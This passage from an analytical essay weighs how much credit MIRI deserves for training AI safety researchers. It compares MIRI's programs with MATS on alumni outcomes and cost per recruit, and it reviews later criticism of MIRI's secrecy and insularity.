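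These six are also the best remembered. A fair sample would be all 83 workshop guests, or all 31 fellows of 2019, including those who now do unrelated work such as writing accounting software.

### How far credit can travel

Alumni who stayed in the field later trained others. Hubinger was one of the first mentors at MATS. MATS named five organisations whose researchers would mentor its autumn 2026 fellows, including Redwood and the AI Futures Project. These students, and anyone they later train, probably should not be added to MIRI's total.

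The difficulty is that each step in such a chain might have happened anyway, and the doubts multiply. Suppose a former MIRI researcher mentors 20 fellows at MATS. There is a 30% chance that he would not be in the field without MIRI. Without him, MATS would have found other mentors for two-thirds of the 20. And of the fellows who then lost their places, 70% would have found another way in. Of the 20 fellows, MIRI can claim

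20 × 0.3 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.6

of a researcher. If the 20 each go on to train 20 more, 400 people can trace their training back to MIRI. By the same arithmetic MIRI's claim on them is about 1.2 researchers, and it depends on five uncertain fractions. If each fraction is half as large as it should be, the answer is wrong by a factor of 32.

The credit can therefore reasonably extend only about one step beyond the alumni themselves, or further when something had no substitute. Mentors are now the scarcest people in the field, so MATS could not easily have replaced an experienced one, and the one-third fraction above may be too low for its first years. The share should also be larger for an organisation that only one founder would have started, but Redwood and the Alignment Research Center both attracted funding and staff quickly, which suggests that others saw the same opportunity.

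MIRI can claim more direct credit for part of Redwood's start. In its strategy update, MIRI says it helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and often sent researchers and engineers there when they did not suit its own unusual research. This was the kind of side benefit Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016. It continued after the workshops had stopped and cost MIRI very little.

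Someone who counts Redwood in MIRI's favour because a MIRI employee left to run it should also count the AI companies that people from the same circle funded or founded, though with less weight.

### MATS and the newer fellowships

MATS now does what MIRI's programs once did, on a much larger scale. One of its cohorts is larger than all of MIRI's summer fellowships combined. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship, and around 120 received offers. It works with about 100 mentors at a time, and in autumn 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year.

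MATS also surveys its former fellows, which MIRI seems never to have done. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 replied. MATS analysed the 106 from its more recent groups and recorded about 95% as working at an AI safety organisation and about 80% as working at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The categories must overlap, and MATS's written summary gives the share at safety nonprofits and companies as 50% to more than 80%. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many former fellows do safety research at AI companies and how many help build the products.

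MATS does not give a response rate. It warns that successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to answer, and it calls the results an upper bound on its impact. MATS separately reports that 80% of the fellows who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. A 2025 review of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, also found a share of about 80%. The reviewer went through the profiles quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and judged by eye whether each person worked in the field. He estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside their safety teams.

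The MATS respondents also said what had helped them:

| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills were the most common single answer, but connections and credentials together received 75 mentions. This partly supports MIRI's defenders, because its programs were too short to teach much mathematics but did introduce people to each other. It also supports Milchior's sense that something was missing from AIRCS, because four days in Bodega Bay gave him no reference or résumé line.

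The newer fellowships have the same credit problem that MIRI and CFAR had. Of 647 alumni in the same review, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. If each program takes credit for all its alumni, the combined total is well above the number of people.

### The cost of a recruit

MATS does not publish a simple cost per fellow, but its advertisements give part of it. For autumn 2026 it offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, about $30,000 per fellow. For the following winter it offered $6,400 a month for 12 weeks and up to $16,000 a month for computing, about $62,000 at most. Housing, meals, travel and staff are extra. If 80% of fellows go on to safety work, the cost for each one who does is roughly $38,000 to $78,000 before those extras.

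AIRCS compares better on cost than one might expect. At the $2,500 a head assumed earlier for travel, food and lodging, its workshops to the end of 2019 cost about $54,000 for each of the 12 graduates who found a safety job or internship. This figure also leaves out salaries. The cost per placement will have fallen if, as CFAR expected, more graduates entered the field later. But a MATS fellow starts a job with several months of supervised research experience, whereas an AIRCS graduate had four days of classes.

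The comparison looks very different for an unrestricted grant. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020. The direct costs of AIRCS and the 2017–2019 summer fellowships were probably around $1 million, assuming $4,000 for each summer fellow. Even if staff time doubled that, about six-sevenths of the money went to other things, mostly research that Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted.

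The strong version of the argument requires charging the whole $14.6 million to the recruits. On the guesses in the attendance table, AIRCS and the 2017–2019 fellowships account for between 32 and 62 people now in the field. That is roughly $235,000 to $455,000 each, several times the price at MATS, even without excluding people who would have joined the field anyway. The same $14.6 million would have paid the stipends and computing of between 235 and 490 MATS fellows.

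But Open Philanthropy could not have bought those places, because it made its last large grant to MIRI in early 2020 and MATS did not start until the end of 2021. Recruits were also worth more when there were fewer of them. The $150,000 standard in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey was roughly a minimum. If a typical MIRI recruit was worth two or three times that, which nobody has shown, the lower part of the price range starts to look defensible.

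In 2026 a donor has many more options. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety fellowships this year, and many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers want experienced researchers who can work without supervision, and they already have more promising beginners than they can train. Reviving AIRCS would add to the number of beginners waiting for a place.

MIRI's new fellowship may be an exception. Several governance programs have accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because few applicants were suitable, and employers have trouble finding people who understand both the technology and policy. A team that works on how to verify an agreement about AI chips is well placed to train such people. But MIRI would have to run more than one small group before a donor could tell whether the fellowship is an exception.

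### Criticism since 2021

Some drawbacks of MIRI's influence became easier to see after the programs ended. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 people in the field, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When they were asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, MIRI came up often.

Two respondents criticised MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agents such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Nine thought the field as a whole had leaned too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought researchers at places like MIRI had been too secretive. *Big Picture AI Safety* adds that secrecy suggests poor results, since hidden work gets little criticism and people with impressive findings are tempted to share them.

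Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that when it did most of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do, though he now thought the best work was all experimental. His defence is reasonable for 2014 but weaker for 2019, when language models existed and he was writing about trained systems. He is also a former MIRI researcher, so he is not neutral.

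Other complaints concerned the community more than the research. Eight respondents called the field too insular, and two of them thought its jargon, such as the use of initials for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, put newcomers off. Four thought people deferred too readily to a few leading figures, including Yudkowsky. Community anchoring has these costs because the shared vocabulary and founding texts that help insiders find each other also make outsiders, such as economists and machine learning professors, feel excluded.

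The interviewer did not choose a representative sample, and 17 people are too few to show how common any of these views is. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so nobody from MIRI could respond to the criticisms.

Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning agenda until she left in 2017, made a more serious complaint in October 2021, in a long LessWrong post about her time at and around MIRI and CFAR. She described a psychotic episode in 2017 and connected it with a setting in which people expected the world to end soon and believed that a handful of them might have to save it. She wrote that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on. She compared MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, a Bay Area group whose former members had recently described psychological harm.

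Readers left hundreds of comments and disagreed about how typical her experience had been. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had defended MIRI's influence in 2014, thought she blamed MIRI and CFAR for harm that came largely from a separate circle of friends she had belonged to. He later added that the person he had placed at the centre of that circle disputed this. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the comments, and MIRI employed many people who reported nothing similar.

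Taylor is one of the five people from the 2013 workshops who had joined MIRI by the end of 2015. A count of recruits includes her as a success even though she did not flourish there.
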